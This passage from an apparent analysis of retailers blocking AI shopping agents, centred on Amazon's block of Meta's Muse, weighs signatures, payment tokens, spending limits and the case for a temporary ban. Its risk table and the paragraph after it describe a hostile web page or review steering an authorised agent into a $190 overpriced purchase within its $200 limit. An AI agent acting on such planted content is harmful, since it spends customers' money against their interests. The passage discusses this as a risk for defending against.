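| The agent company keeps or resells listings | Contract with the agent company | Partly | The shop can't see how the company uses the pages |
| An agent holds items in a cart for hours | Limits for each account | Mostly | People with several accounts |
| The agent buys from a fake shop | Token limited to a named seller | Partly | A fake shop that the customer approves |
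| **A web page deceives an authorised agent** | Narrow permissions and confirmation | **Largely uncovered** | Any harm the permissions still allow |
| **An authorised agent chooses badly** | Confirmation and returns | **Largely uncovered** | Mistakes the customer doesn't notice |

The two largely uncovered risks both arise because signatures and tokens can prove that an agent has permission, but not that it is using the permission well. If a hostile review steers an agent to an overpriced $190 monitor, the signature and token are still valid and the purchase is still within the $200 limit.

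Narrow permissions at least keep the damage small. A deceived agent with a $50 limit can waste no more than $50, while one with the customer's password may be able to use every saved card. A full ban prevents both losses at a shop that imposes one, but also stops the purchases agents get right.

### The case for a temporary ban

A cautious retailer could still have shut agents out until after the holidays. The most popular agents mostly used store pages, so a shop could have spent months building a protocol connection and still had to deal with Muse on its website. Amazon also said that Muse didn't identify itself, which would have left shops with no signature to check.

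The standards were unfinished too. The working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, had planned to submit a specification for bot authentication in April 2026, but Meunier and Major were still revising their draft in August. A retailer that built for the draft might have had to change its system later.

Integration also takes work. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* lists 22 areas to test across three levels of integration and recommends trying five kinds of agent. Not every shop needs the highest level, and a shop that uses Cloudflare can leave much of the signature checking to it. Visa's *From bot to buyer* acknowledges that merchants can't practically build a custom integration for every AI platform, which is one reason Visa promotes a common protocol. This work is a good excuse for a small shop not to integrate, but a weaker one for Amazon, one of the world's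 largest technology companies.

Because the liability rules are untested, a retailer might reasonably wait to see how banks treat the first disputes over agent orders before accepting many of them. Many retailers also avoid major website changes in November. A faulty checkout update could cost a shop far more in lost human orders than it would gain from agents, which placed at most about one order in 250. Even Walmart began its Gateway as a beta for companies and developers.

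These reasons support a short ban on agent checkout better than they support Amazon's policy. Browsing without signing in needs no payment token and raises no question about who approved an order. When Amazon blocked Muse, almost ten weeks before Black Friday, Visa's protocol and Mastercard's framework had been public for nearly a year. Amazon could have promised to review the block in January, or named the controls Meta had to adopt before it would lift the block, but it is not known to have done either.
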